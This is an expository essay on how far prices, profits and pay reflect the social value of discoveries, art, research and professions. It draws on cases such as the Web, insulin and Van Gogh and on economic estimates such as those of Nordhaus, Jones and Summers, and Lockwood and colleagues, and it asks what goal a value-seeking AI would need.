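Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web in 1989 while working at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN put the software in the public domain on 30 April 1993 (*Twenty years of a free, open web*). Berners-Lee received his salary and, much later, a knighthood and several large prizes. In 2021 he sold a digital token representing the original code for $5.4 million.

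Users have gained far more than that. When Brynjolfsson, Collis and Felix Eggers surveyed Americans in 2017, the median respondent wanted $17,530 to give up search engines for a year. But Berners-Lee probably couldn't have made a fortune by charging for the Web. In early 1993 it had a popular rival called Gopher, developed at the University of Minnesota. That February the university announced licence fees for some commercial uses. According to The History of the Web, users were outraged and began looking for alternatives, and IBM refused to support any protocol with a restrictive licence. Berners-Lee had been discussing an open-source licence with CERN, but he now asked for no restrictions.

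Each new user made the Web more useful to the others, so a fee would have reduced its value as well as its audience. CERN counted more than 500 web servers by late 1993. If CERN had charged, the Web might have declined as Gopher did, and an AI told to maximise CERN's licence revenue could have destroyed most of the surplus while earning very little. As with insulin, the low price only shows who received the benefit. It is harder to say what the invention itself added, since people would probably have built some other network of linked pages, though perhaps a less open one. According to Scientific American, some groups were already trying to monopolise the Web as a commercial product.

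### The million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture that limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a simple estimate. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for a solution. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of code, which a computer can check step by step, and that it came without a paper to explain it.

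Nobody has received the prize. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute calls the proof a moment "of enormous historic significance" but announces no award, and it expects the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. Under the institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution must first appear in a suitable publication, normally a refereed journal. It must then survive at least two years of examination and win general acceptance among mathematicians before a committee studies it. An award before December 2028 is therefore very unlikely. The institute can divide the money, include people whose earlier insights were crucial, or pay nothing. The rules refer to persons, solvers and their heirs, and don't mention AI.

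A foundation chose the $1 million figure 26 years ago, along with the same amount for each of six other problems, and no buyers bid, so it is not a market price. No one can yet say whether it is too low. Mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and had proved many results that depend on it, so learning that it is true changes their work less than one might expect. Any practical benefit would come mostly from ideas in the proof that people can use elsewhere, and they have hardly begun to extract them. People who think knowledge has worth apart from its benefits may still consider the proof priceless, but the size of the prize is no evidence for or against their view.

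### Painters nobody remembers

These cases are famous because the work eventually succeeded. Thousands of other painters sold nothing, and their work still interests nobody. Their lack of sales apparently reflected the worth of their work, but nobody writes about them. An estimate of how well prices track worth would have to include them.

Suppose a city has 10,100 painters. The 10,000 who sell cheaply include 20 whom later generations consider great, and the 100 who sell at high prices include 10. Two thirds of the great painters are underpaid, but a high-priced painter is still 50 times as likely to be great as a low-priced one. Price can therefore be a useful signal even if most geniuses are underpaid.

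This weakens the argument from examples but doesn't refute it. If most of the lasting value in art comes from those 30 people, an AI that funded only the 100 expensive painters would lose two thirds of that value. Success also gives too favorable a picture in one respect, because some good work is never reconsidered. The abbey burned many of Mendel's papers after his death, and if his printed article had also been lost, nobody would now cite him as a neglected genius.

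In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment that avoided the problem of hindsight by following every work from the start. On their website, 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download those they liked. Some visitors could not see what others had chosen, so their downloads gave a rough measure of each song's appeal. The rest were split into eight groups and could see how often their own group had downloaded each song. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but the success of the others varied widely between groups. One song came first in one group and fortieth in another. The downloads were free, so this is evidence about popularity rather than prices. It suggests that market success loosely reflects quality, and that luck matters a lot for works of middling quality.

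### Who would have found it next?

Many inventions and discoveries were made by two or more people independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them, including the calculus. When someone else would have made a discovery later, the first discoverer's contribution is roughly the yearly benefit times the number of years they brought it forward. For example, if a discovery is worth $1 billion a year for a century and a rival would have made it three years later, the discoverer contributed about $3 billion of the $100 billion total.

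Many researchers came close to discovering insulin. *On the occasion of the centennial of insulin therapy (1922–2022)* recounts that the US patent office rejected the first application from Banting and his colleagues in Toronto because the German doctor Georg Zülzer had patented a pancreas extract in 1912. The Toronto team had to show that its extract was purer and that patients could keep taking it. *Evolution of insulin therapy* adds that Israel Kleiner in New York lowered the blood sugar of diabetic dogs with an extract in 1915, and that Nicolae Paulescu in Romania did the same in 1916. War and a change of job interrupted their work. By the time the Toronto team got its patent, John Murlin at the University of Rochester was developing an extract too. Without the Toronto team, patients would probably have had usable insulin within several years. Having it those years earlier saved a great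 many lives, but that is a small part of the century of benefit that people usually credit to the team.

The same reasoning can also show that a market overpays someone. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876, and Bell got the patent. If Gray's design would have done the job, Bell's fortune far exceeded the difference his invention made. Collections of neglected geniuses include only makers who were paid too little.

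Art is different, since nobody but Van Gogh would have painted *Blossoming Chestnut Trees*. But if he hadn't painted, people would have hung other pictures. Their loss would have been the difference in value between his pictures and the replacements, which depends on how highly one thinks of Van Gogh.

### Fame, interest and merit

Makers also receive rewards other than money. The insulin team fought bitterly over credit. According to *Starvation in the Midst of Plenty*, Banting was furious at having to share the 1923 Nobel Prize with John Macleod, the head of the laboratory, and money seems to have had little or nothing to do with the quarrel. In 2010 the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman turned down the Clay Institute's $1 million for proving the Poincaré conjecture. Less eminent scientists make similar choices. In 2004 the economist Scott Stern compared job offers to young biologists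 and found that employers who let them publish their research paid about a quarter less.

Low pay may therefore mean that the work is attractive, not that buyers undervalue it. This is a good answer to the claim that the artists and scientists were treated unjustly, at least for those who lived to enjoy their fame, but it doesn't make pay a better measure of value. If scientists accept less because they love the work, their wages fall even further below what the work is worth to everyone else.

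Hayek would have rejected the complaint about injustice for another reason. He denied that market rewards follow merit, and argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that a free market rewards people according to the value of their results to others. Suppose one chemist works for twenty years and finds nothing, while another spills a flask and discovers a useful glue. Buyers will pay the second chemist and not the first. Hayek thought this was right, because buyers can judge a glue, but nobody can judge how hard a stranger tried or how much temptation they resisted.

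Hayek was right that "Van Gogh deserved better" is no objection to prices as a measure of value. But the objection about Mendel is that his results were valuable to people who paid nothing for them, because they lived later or could use the results for free. That objection relies on Hayek's own standard, value to other people, and not on what Mendel deserved. Hayek accepted that markets can't take proper care of everything, and in the same book he defended rich individuals partly because they can back art, research and unpopular ideas that have no paying customers yet.

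### Markets that paid for great art

In *In Praise of Commercial Culture* (1998), Tyler Cowen argues that commerce has historically supported great art, contrary to the romantic picture of the starving artist. Shakespeare owned a share of a profitable theatre company, and Rubens ran a large workshop that sold to customers across Europe. Haydn, Mozart and Beethoven bargained hard over money. The French Impressionists, whom the official exhibition kept rejecting, sold through private dealers instead. Cowen also stresses that a growing economy makes art cheaper to produce and gives artists more ways to support themselves, such as day jobs and family money.

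This is strong evidence against the view that commerce and greatness exclude each other. But Cowen chooses successes, just as his opponents choose failures, so we can't learn from his list how often markets overlook good work. It does show that people who want more great art have reason to want a rich society with many independent buyers, since an artist rejected by one dealer can try another.

Van Gogh's career partly supports Cowen's case. His brother Theo earned about 12,000 francs a year from a commercial gallery, two thirds of it as a share of the profits, and spent roughly a seventh of his income on Vincent. So people who bought other artists' pictures indirectly paid for *The Red Vineyard* and *Three Sunflowers*. But Theo sent the money because he loved Vincent and believed in his work, not because Vincent's pictures had sold. A market can finance great work through people willing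 to ignore the work's current price.

### What a price-seeking AI would have done

If Theo had let an AI manage his money in 1889 and told it to maximise income from each artist, it would have cut Vincent off, since years of payments had produced almost no sales. An AI told to maximise the resale value of the canvases twenty years later might have kept paying, if it could have predicted that value. So Van Gogh's case counts against goals based on current prices, but a patient investor could have made the right decision while caring only about money.

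A longer time horizon would not have protected the insulin patients or kept the Web free. An AI that maximised the discoverers' revenue would have charged dying people as much as they could pay, and it would have ignored Mendel's work because nobody could earn anything from it. These cases are a decisive objection to using makers' pay or revenue as an AI's goal, but not to using total surplus, since giving away the Web and selling insulin at cost both score very well by that measure.

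An AI that used total surplus as its measure would still need an estimate of a discovery's value before the discovery had any users. Experts misjudged the value of Mendel's work in 1866. An AI might make better estimates, but it couldn't learn how from prices alone.

It also matters whether the AI counts the whole surplus from its discoveries or only the difference it makes. Suppose it can either finish a drug one week before a rival company does or study a neglected disease that nobody else will work on for ten years. The drug is worth $1 billion a year, and a treatment for the disease is worth $50 million a year. An AI that counts the whole surplus would choose the drug, even though finishing it a week early adds only about $19 million and working on the neglected disease adds about $500 million.

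## How much of the value of new ideas their makers receive

Mendel and the discoverers of insulin are famous because their work succeeded, so their stories can't be used to estimate what a typical innovator receives. Economists have tried to measure appropriability, the share of an innovation's benefit that its maker collects, for whole economies. If every maker collected the same 5%, prices would understate the value of new ideas but still rank them in roughly the right order. But if some makers collect half and others almost nothing, an AI that follows prices will choose the wrong ideas.

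### From 7% to 2.2%

The best-known estimate is by the economist William Nordhaus. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he calculated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Schumpeterian profits are what a company earns from an innovation beyond the normal return on its investment.

In the model, every company in a competitive industry makes a product for $100 and sells it for $100. One company then finds a process that cuts the cost to $90. If it can keep a fraction α of the saving, it charges $90 + α × $10. With α at 7%, the price is $90.70, so the company earns 70 cents on each unit and the buyer saves $9.30.

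The company's advantage doesn't last, because rivals copy the process, the patent expires, or somebody finds a better method. Nordhaus assumes that the maker's initial share, α, shrinks at a constant rate λ, so after θ years it is αe^(−λθ). If λ is 20% a year, an initial share of 7% falls to 2.6% after five years and to less than 1% after ten. The cost saving continues, and buyers get nearly all of it.

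In a real industry, new improvements keep arriving while the profits from old ones fade. If productivity grows at a steady rate *h*, the two effects balance when

extra profit as a share of cost = αh / (λ − h)

With productivity growth of 1% a year, this comes to 0.07 × 0.01 / 0.19, or about 0.4%.

Nordhaus used this relationship to estimate α from government statistics. If innovators keep much of the value they create, profit margins should be clearly higher when productivity grows faster. He compared margins with productivity growth for all US private business outside farming, which he excluded because much of a farm's capital is land. Eight versions of the comparison gave values of α between 5.9% and 10.4%, and he took 7% as his central figure.

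The last step is to compare the maker's earnings with the total savings over all future years. Suppose an innovation saves $100 in its first year and 3% more each year as the economy grows. If future money is discounted at 10% a year, the total savings are worth $100 / (0.10 − 0.03), or $1,429 today. The maker receives $7 in the first year, and the maker's share of the savings then shrinks by 20% a year, so the maker's earnings are worth $7 / (0.10 − 0.03 + 0.20), or $26. That is 1.8% of the total. Nordhaus reports 2.2% from the same inputs, probably because he handled the timing differently. His estimates range from 1.3% to 3.3%.

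Nordhaus used the result to explain the stock market bubble of the late 1990s, when shares in computer, software and communications companies gained nearly $6 trillion in value. In his example, a gain of that size made sense if the companies could keep 90% of the benefits of faster progress, but if they kept 7%, their extra profits were worth about $410 billion. Investors had apparently seen that the technology was useful and assumed that its makers would be paid accordingly. A revised version of the paper, Nordhaus (2005), calls this the "alchemist fallacy", because someone who learned to turn lead into gold would not stay rich for long if everyone else could soon do it too.

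### What the 2.2% leaves out

Inventors and their employers receive more than 2.2 cents of every dollar of benefit, because that figure counts only Schumpeterian profit. A company that spends $10 million on research and earns back the $10 million plus an ordinary return has no Schumpeterian profit. The figure therefore excludes the researchers' salaries and everything investors need to make the research worth funding.

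Nordhaus also had to assume how fast profits fade. He used 20% a year, based on data on how long owners keep renewing their patents, while other estimates range from 10% to 25%. This rate greatly affects α, which falls to between 1.5% and 5.2% if profits fade at 10% a year. It affects the overall share less, because a small advantage that lasts can be worth as much as a large one that disappears quickly.

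A more serious problem is that profits and productivity both rise in booms, for reasons unrelated to innovation. Because of this, Nordhaus got impossible results when he tried to estimate year-to-year changes directly, including profits that grew with age instead of fading. The same problem could affect his main estimates, in which case the true share may be even lower. The method also treats all productivity growth as innovation and combines the profits of all businesses, so it doesn't separate inventors' profits from imitators'. And it covers only the United States, although American companies profit from their ideas abroad and benefit from foreign ones at home.

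The 2.2% is thus good evidence that extra profits are small compared with the gains from innovation, but not a precise multiplier. It is also an average, so the share can vary between fields. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) contrasts weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and nobody can charge for it, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents may let companies keep a large part of the benefit.

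### What a dollar of research brings

Another approach is to compare the total benefit of research with its cost. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022), the economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers do this by imagining that a country stops all research for one year and then resumes exactly the projects it had planned. (Benjamin Jones is not the Jones who estimated how much to spend on AI safety.) The country saves a year of research spending but reaches every later level of productivity a year late, so in each future year it is poorer by one year's growth.

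The benefit of each dollar spent on research is then

(g / r) / (x / y)

where *g* is the growth rate of income per person, *r* is the discount rate, and *x/y* is research spending as a share of output. For the United States, Jones and Summers use growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and research spending of 2.7%. Being 1.8% richer in every future year is worth 0.018 / 0.05, or 36% of one year's output. Dividing that by 2.7% gives $13.30 of benefit per dollar.

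This method has two advantages over studies of particular inventions. It counts the cost of failed projects, which people rarely write case studies about. It also ignores gains that one company makes at another's expense, because these don't raise total output. But it assumes that growth would stop without research, and that the benefits arrive at once and need no other spending. Jones and Summers relax these assumptions one at a time:

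| Change to the baseline | Benefit per dollar |
| --- | --- |
| None | $13.30 |
| Discount the future at 10% a year | $6.70 |
| Benefits arrive after 10 years | $8.10 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| Add businesses' net investment (4.0% of output) to the cost | $5.30 |
| Add all investment that raises capital per worker (6.3% of output) | $4.00 |

The investment rows matter most because research may not deserve all the credit for the value of a new idea. A design for a better microprocessor is useless until somebody builds factories to make the chip and other companies buy machines that contain it.

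Other corrections raise the estimate. If official statistics overstate inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, as a US commission concluded in 1996, real growth has been faster than reported and the benefit is $21.50 per dollar. Counting longer lives, which barely appear in GDP, would also raise the estimate.

Jones and Summers conclude that it is hard to get an average return below $4. But they mention that if half of productivity growth would happen without any investment, for instance because workers get better with practice, the figure in the last row of the table falls to $2. They could not measure how much growth happens without investment. A return of $2 would still be excellent, but it is far below $13.30.

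All these figures are averages, and the next dollar of research may bring less than the average dollar. Jones and Summers use a standard growth model that allows for diminishing returns and estimate the benefit of an extra dollar at between $3.70 and $11.40. The benefit depends on whether today's discoveries make later ones easier or use up the easy ones, and nobody knows which is true.

Nordhaus's 2.2% counts innovators' extra profits but not the money they need to recover their costs. If research brings $13.30 in benefits per dollar spent, the people who pay for it have to collect 7.5% of the benefit to recover their money. At $5 per dollar, which Jones and Summers consider conservative, they need 20%. With the extra profits added, innovators as a group would receive roughly 10% to 22% of the benefit, most of which only covers their costs. This estimate is rough because governments pay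 for part of the research and don't need to earn anything back.

### Neighbours and rivals

Economists compare companies to find out which research has the largest spillovers, because national totals can't show this. A company's research and development affects other companies in two opposite ways. Those that use similar technology can learn from it, while those that sell similar products may lose customers because of it. A study that combines the two effects could easily conclude that research has no spillovers.

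Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated what companies gain by learning from each other's research from what they lose when a rival's research draws away their customers. They measured how close US companies were in technology, based on whether they patented in the same fields, and how close they were in the market, based on whether they sold in the same industries. A maker of medical scanners and a maker of cameras, for example, might patent similar sensors without competing for customers. When a field becomes promising, though, all the companies in it may spend more on research and also do better, even if none learns from the others. To deal with this, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax breaks, which make some companies' research cheaper whether or not their field is promising. They found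 that research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the company that paid for it.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the study with data up to 2015 and nearly three times as many companies. An extra $100 spent on research raised total output by about $57.70 a year and brought the company itself $13.60, compared with $55.00 and $20.70 in the original study.

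In the formula that Lucking and colleagues use for the private return, only about $3.50 of the $13.60 is extra output from the company's own research. The other $10.10 is business taken from rivals. The gain to companies with similar technology is about $54.20. On these numbers, most of the company's reward isn't a share of the social benefit, so the figures don't mean that companies keep about a quarter of the value they create. A project's profit could be high because it hurts competitors rather than because it adds much.

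That split is uncertain. The effect of a company's research on its own output was almost three times as large in the 2013 data. The calculation also treats all companies as alike and assumes that half of a rival's loss in value reflects lost sales volume rather than lower prices. The evidence for a large spillover to technological neighbours is stronger, since the spillover appears in both samples and holds in the test with tax breaks.

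Bloom and colleagues also found that research by smaller companies has lower social returns, because these companies tend to work in technological niches where few others can use what they learn. So two companies that earn the same profit from research may have done very different amounts of good.

### Research that nobody has to sell

Governments fund research whose results companies can use for free, so its benefits appear mostly in other people's productivity. These benefits are hard to measure because governments may spend more on research when the economy is already doing well. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied the history of every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five large US agencies and classified the changes. They then traced innovation and productivity in the years that followed.

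In a 2025 revision of their study, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate a return of 140% to 210% on government research outside defence. An extra dollar of such research would add roughly $1.40 to $2.10 to output each year, more than twice the social return that Lucking and colleagues found for company research. The size of the return is uncertain because the evidence comes from a limited number of political decisions, and gains that take many years to arrive are hard to attribute to any one of them. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2026), Fieldhouse and Mertens argue that the high estimates are broadly in line with earlier work on private and total research.

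Defence research had no significant effect on productivity. The likely reason, according to the think tank ITIF's (2024) summary of an earlier version of the work, is that the results often take a long time to reach the public. The research may still have been valuable, because productivity statistics don't count national security. But the finding shows that two budgets of the same size, spent on similar scientists and equipment, can have very different spillovers.

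Open source software, which anyone may use and modify without paying, is a more extreme case. *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimates that rewriting every widely used package once would cost $4.15 billion. It estimates that the cost would be $8.8 trillion, about 2,000 times as much, if every company that used a package had to write its own version. According to The Decoder, the estimates combine a survey of the open source code inside companies' products with data on the code that runs companies' websites.

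The larger number, $8.8 trillion, is a poor measure of what users would pay. Imagine a package that costs $100,000 to write and has 10,000 companies as users. By the second method it is worth $1 billion. But if it disappeared, the companies wouldn't each write their own. Somebody would write it once and sell copies, perhaps for $500 each, and the users would lose $5 million. Many would do without it. The $8.8 trillion is better understood as a measure of how much duplicated work free copying avoids. It is also imprecise. *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024) gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

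The $4.15 billion also doesn't measure what the programmers earned, since many write open source code as part of a salaried job and others do it for nothing. The study's most useful finding here may be how unevenly the value is spread. The abstract, which the programmer Willison (2024) quotes, attributes 96% of the larger figure to 5% of the developers. Far more companies use their code than other people's, though it isn't thousands of times harder to write. A price based on the cost of writing it would reflect almost none of that difference.

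### Pay that exceeds the contribution

The makers discussed so far receive less than they add, but some people receive more. Suppose a trader pays $1 million for a faster data link and learns a company's results one second before everybody else. She makes $5 million by buying shares from people who haven't seen the news. The share price becomes accurate a second sooner, which helps nobody decide what to build or whom to hire. Her $5 million came from the sellers, and the link used up $1 million worth of cable and labour. Economists use the term "rent seeking" for effort spent on getting a larger share of existing wealth instead of adding to it.

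Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2015), in *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, collected estimates of how much each profession benefits or harms everyone else, beyond what its members earn. They divided each total by the profession's income to get an externality per dollar of pay. The fourth column below multiplies this by the median income and adds the result to that income, assuming, as they do, that every dollar earned in a profession has the same effect on others.

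| Profession | Median income, 2005 | Effect on others per $1 earned | Income plus effect on others | Basis of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | $113,000 | −$0.10 | $102,000 | Countries with more law students grew more slowly |
| Finance | $85,000 | −$0.33 | $57,000 | Fees paid to fund managers for trying to beat the market |
| Engineering | $73,000 | +$0.15 | $84,000 | Countries with more engineering students grew faster |
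| Research | $62,000 | +$9.28 | $637,000 | What people would pay for the longer lives that medical research made possible |
| Teaching | $43,000 | +$2.28 | $141,000 | Pupils' higher earnings later, minus teachers' pay |

Ranked from highest to lowest income, the professions are law, finance, engineering, research and teaching, but when their effect on others is added to income, the order becomes research, teaching, law, engineering and finance. An AI that advised talented students to take the best-paid job would steer them away from research and teaching, the two professions that do the most for other people.

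The numbers are much less certain than the table suggests. Lockwood and colleagues call them "highly uncertain extrapolations" from studies that were mostly designed to measure something else. The figures for law and engineering come from a single comparison of countries, which may differ in many other ways. The research figure credits all professors and scientists with the gains from medicine alone. A lower estimate, based on how much universities help nearby companies, is $1.50 per dollar instead of $9.28. Under that estimate, researchers would add about $155,000 and still rank first, but only narrowly.

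Lockwood and colleagues assumed that medicine, the arts, sales and real estate have no effect on others, mostly because they found no usable estimate. For management, they had to choose between research that attributes chief executives' pay to skill, which implies no externality, and research that attributes much of it to bargaining at shareholders' expense, which implies a loss to others of about 60 cents per dollar earned. In the version published in 2017, they say the evidence shows that high-paying professions tend to harm others and low-paying ones tend to benefit them. That generalisation is less certain than the contrast between individual professions such as research and finance, because they measured only five professions and the effect of management, the largest well-paid group, is disputed.

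If nobody tried to beat the market, share prices would contain little information, and investors would have trouble telling good companies from bad. But a further difficulty with the estimate for finance is that the industry could be good on average and still do harm if it grew, as the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours points out in *Which professions are paid too much given their value to society?* Lockwood and colleagues have some evidence for this, since share and bond prices have become no better at predicting profits since 1960, although the industry has grown enormously. An AI deciding where one more graduate should work needs to know the effect of adding that graduate, but most of these studies measure the average effect.

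### Would a single correction be enough?

If makers always received the same fraction of the benefit, an AI could correct for this by multiplying every price by a constant. But ranking projects by their makers' profit could still put them in the wrong order. Suppose makers receive 10% of the benefit. A project that costs $1 million and brings $100 million of benefit earns its maker a profit of $9 million, while one that costs $15 million and brings $200 million of benefit earns only $5 million. Yet after costs, the second adds $185 million to the world and the first $99 million. Profit includes only a tenth of the benefit but all of the cost, so ranking by profit is biased against expensive projects. Counting only the makers' share would leave the ranking unchanged only if the AI ranked projects by benefit per dollar spent.

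But the share of the benefit that makers collect varies from nearly zero to more than all of it. Drug companies keep a good part of what their patents are worth, while weather forecasters and open source programmers can't charge their users. Company research earns a good private return partly by taking business from rivals, and some traders are paid for making others poorer. No single multiplier can turn makers' earnings into a measure of the benefit, because it would still count harmful work as a gain.

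As Arrow pointed out, an easily copied idea earns its maker little, however useful it is. An AI that followed profits would therefore tend to favour a patentable variation on an existing drug over a basic discovery about the disease, even if the discovery would help many more people.

Lockwood and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how much a general correction can achieve. In it, the government can use an income tax to push people out of harmful professions, but a scientist and a trader who earn the same salary pay the same tax. The best income tax raises welfare by only 1.2% compared with no tax. Adding a subsidy for research raises the gain to 37% in one version of the model and to nearly 100% in another. These two figures depend on the doubtful research estimate and on how quickly extra researchers run out of useful things to do, so they are weak evidence of the gain's real size.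 The comparison does show why a correction has to depend on what people do, not just what they are paid.

An AI could start by using a different multiplier for each broad kind of work, and the evidence is probably good enough to rank public research above high-speed trading. It is too weak for finer distinctions, because the value of work also varies within a profession. The studies give the same multiplier to an engineer who designs a new product that other companies will learn from and one who takes apart a competitor's product to copy it. They also don't distinguish a trader who races to act on news a second early from one who bets against a housing bubble years before it bursts.

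## Whose money is counted

An AI that could correct for every spillover would still have to decide how to value the benefits. Total surplus, Posner's measure of wealth and most shadow prices value them at what people would pay, which gives more weight to the preferences of people with more money.

Suppose a drilling rig is available for a day and can drill one well. Helen has $100,000 a year and would pay $1,000 for a well to water her garden. Samuel has $2,000 a year and would pay $100 for a well near his house. Measured in money, Helen's well is worth ten times as much.

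To compare what the wells would do for them, we have to assume something about how much a dollar matters at different incomes. Economists usually assume that each extra dollar adds less well-being than the one before, which they call diminishing marginal utility. In a simple version, a person's utility is the natural logarithm of their income, so doubling an income always adds the same amount. The most a person would pay for a well is the sum that would leave them no better off than without it, so

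utility of the well = ln(income) − ln(income − willingness to pay)

For Helen, this is ln(100,000) − ln(99,000), or about 0.010. For Samuel, it is ln(2,000) − ln(1,900), or about 0.051. His well adds about five times as much utility as hers, although he would pay only a tenth as much for it.

The calculation assumes that Helen and Samuel would get the same utility from the same income, which nobody can check directly. The economist Abba Lerner answered this well in 1944. If we don't know which of two people gets more out of money, giving one a larger share is as likely to favour the wrong person as the right one. Because marginal utility diminishes, the expected loss from a wrong guess is larger than the expected gain from a right one. So our ignorance is a reason to treat them alike while still counting the difference in their incomes.

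### A few more inches

Posner gave an example in his textbook *Economic Analysis of Law*. Pituitary extract, which contains growth hormone, is scarce and very expensive. A poor family has a child who will be a dwarf without it. They can't afford it, and couldn't even if they could borrow against what the child would earn at normal height. A rich family buys the extract to add a few inches to a child who will reach normal height anyway. Posner accepted that the extract is more valuable to the rich family in his sense of the word, even though it would bring more happiness to the poor one. He concluded that efficiency has limits as an ethical standard.

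Posner's poor family would be outbid even if banks worked perfectly, because the child's extra earnings are worth less than the price. A defender of prices therefore can't blame the banks for refusing a sensible loan.

Until 1985, American doctors relied on human growth hormone taken from the pituitary glands of dead people. It was scarce, but they didn't auction it, and a government-funded agency supplied much of it to children who had a medical need. A synthetic version then ended the shortage, so using the hormone to make one child a few inches taller no longer deprived another child of treatment.

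Glick and Lozada quote the legal scholar C. Edwin Baker on a starker example from Posner, in which two men are dying in a desert with one barrel of water. If the water goes to whoever would pay more, the richer man gets it. But if the poorer man already owned the barrel, he presumably wouldn't sell it at any price. Who lives therefore depends on who owned the water at the start, which is an instance of the circularity that Coleman and Dworkin found in Posner's theory.

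### How much happier money makes people

The logarithm is an assumption, but researchers can compare it with what people report about their lives. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin examined 30 surveys from 19 countries. Within each country, richer people said they were happier than poorer people, but he found little sign that richer countries were happier, or that Americans had become happier as they grew richer after the Second World War. A possible explanation is that people compare themselves with their neighbours, so one person's pay rise makes others a little less content.

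Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers used much more data in their 2008 and 2013 studies, including Gallup polls from about 150 countries. They found that when income was twice as high, life satisfaction was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, both within countries and between them. They found no income at which the increase stopped. Easterlin still maintained that growth doesn't raise happiness over long periods. His best example is the United States, where average reported happiness has hardly risen since the 1970s.

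Other studies asked how people feel from day to day. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed about 450,000 responses from Americans and found that feelings stopped improving at an income of about $75,000. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth analysed 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans, whom a phone app had contacted at random moments. He found instead that well-being kept rising with the logarithm of income, by about 0.08 standard deviations for each doubling.

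Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published the result in 2023. They found that happiness stopped rising at an income of about $100,000 for the unhappiest 15% to 20% of people, but kept rising for everyone else. Households on $250,000 scored only about five points higher on a 100-point scale than households on $15,000. In 2024 Killingsworth added data on people worth millions or billions of dollars, who were clearly more satisfied with their lives than people earning $100,000.

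The weight given to each person's dollars depends more on the shape of the relationship between income and well-being than on its size. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, then a dollar is worth half as much to a person with twice the income, as the calculation for the wells assumed. In 2008 Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell estimated from surveys in more than 50 countries that the value of a dollar falls slightly faster than this as income rises.

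But all these studies compare people who differ in other ways too. Being healthy and cheerful may help people earn more. The answer scales also have a maximum, so someone who already rates their life ten out of ten can't report an improvement. This could make the benefits of money seem to level off even if they don't.

Experiments avoid the first problem. In 2022 Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn reported on 200 people in seven countries who had each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors. Recipients in the lower-income countries gained three times as much happiness as those in the higher-income ones. But in a larger American experiment, a thousand people with low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and an early reduction in their stress had faded by the second year. There is good evidence that a dollar usually does more for a poorer person, but it is much too weak to show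 exactly how much more.

### Weighting each dollar by income

Economists can build diminishing marginal utility into cost-benefit analysis by multiplying each person's gains and losses by a weight:

weight = (reference income / person's income)^η

The exponent η (eta) determines how fast the value of a dollar falls as income rises. When η is zero, every dollar counts the same, and when it is one, the weights match logarithmic utility. The choice of η matters a great deal for Helen and Samuel.

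| η | Value of a dollar to Samuel, compared with Helen | Utility of Samuel's well, compared with Helen's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The same | 0.1 times |
| 0.5 | 7 times | 0.7 times |
| 1 | 50 times | 5 times |
| 1.4 | 239 times | 25 times |
| 2 | 2,500 times | 260 times |

If η is below about 0.6, Helen should have the rig after all.

In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its instructions to federal agencies on analysing regulations. The revision let agencies use income weights, with a suggested exponent of 1.4. A dollar of benefit to a person on half the median income would count as $2.64, and a dollar to a person on twice the median as 38 cents. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version, under which agencies add up unweighted dollars and describe separately who gains and who loses.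 The British Treasury's guidance, the Green Book, has also allowed weights, with an exponent of 1.3.

Governments that reject income weights often use them without saying so. In 1995 a report for the UN's climate panel valued a statistical life at about $1.5 million in rich countries and a tenth of that or less in poor ones, because poor people would pay less to avoid the same risk. Delegates from developing countries were outraged. If willingness to pay for safety rises in proportion to income, logarithmic weights cancel the difference exactly. So American agencies, which use a single value of life, already weight by income when they count deaths, but not when they count other costs and benefits.

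### Who pays the bill

Income weights help only when the people who benefit are different from the people who pay. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains why in *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare* (2007). If a poor household would pay at most $20 for safer drinking water, and a new rule adds $50 to its water bill, the rule leaves it worse off by its own judgment. No income weight can change that, because the weight multiplies both figures. The household may well be poor because of some injustice, but Sunstein points out that the remedy is to give it more money, not to make it buy things it doesn't want at the price.

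Businesses pass on the cost of new rules more often than people expect. When American states introduced compensation for injured workers, nonunion workers' wages fell by almost exactly the value of the benefits. Water companies likewise pass the cost of new rules on to their customers.

In another version of Sunstein's example, the household pays only $5 of the $50, and the company's owners and employees pay the other $45. The household now gains a net $15, but the rule still fails a test that adds up dollars, because the others lose $45. The rule raises welfare if a dollar matters more than three times as much to the household as to the owners and employees. With logarithmic utility, this is true if they have more than three times the household's income.

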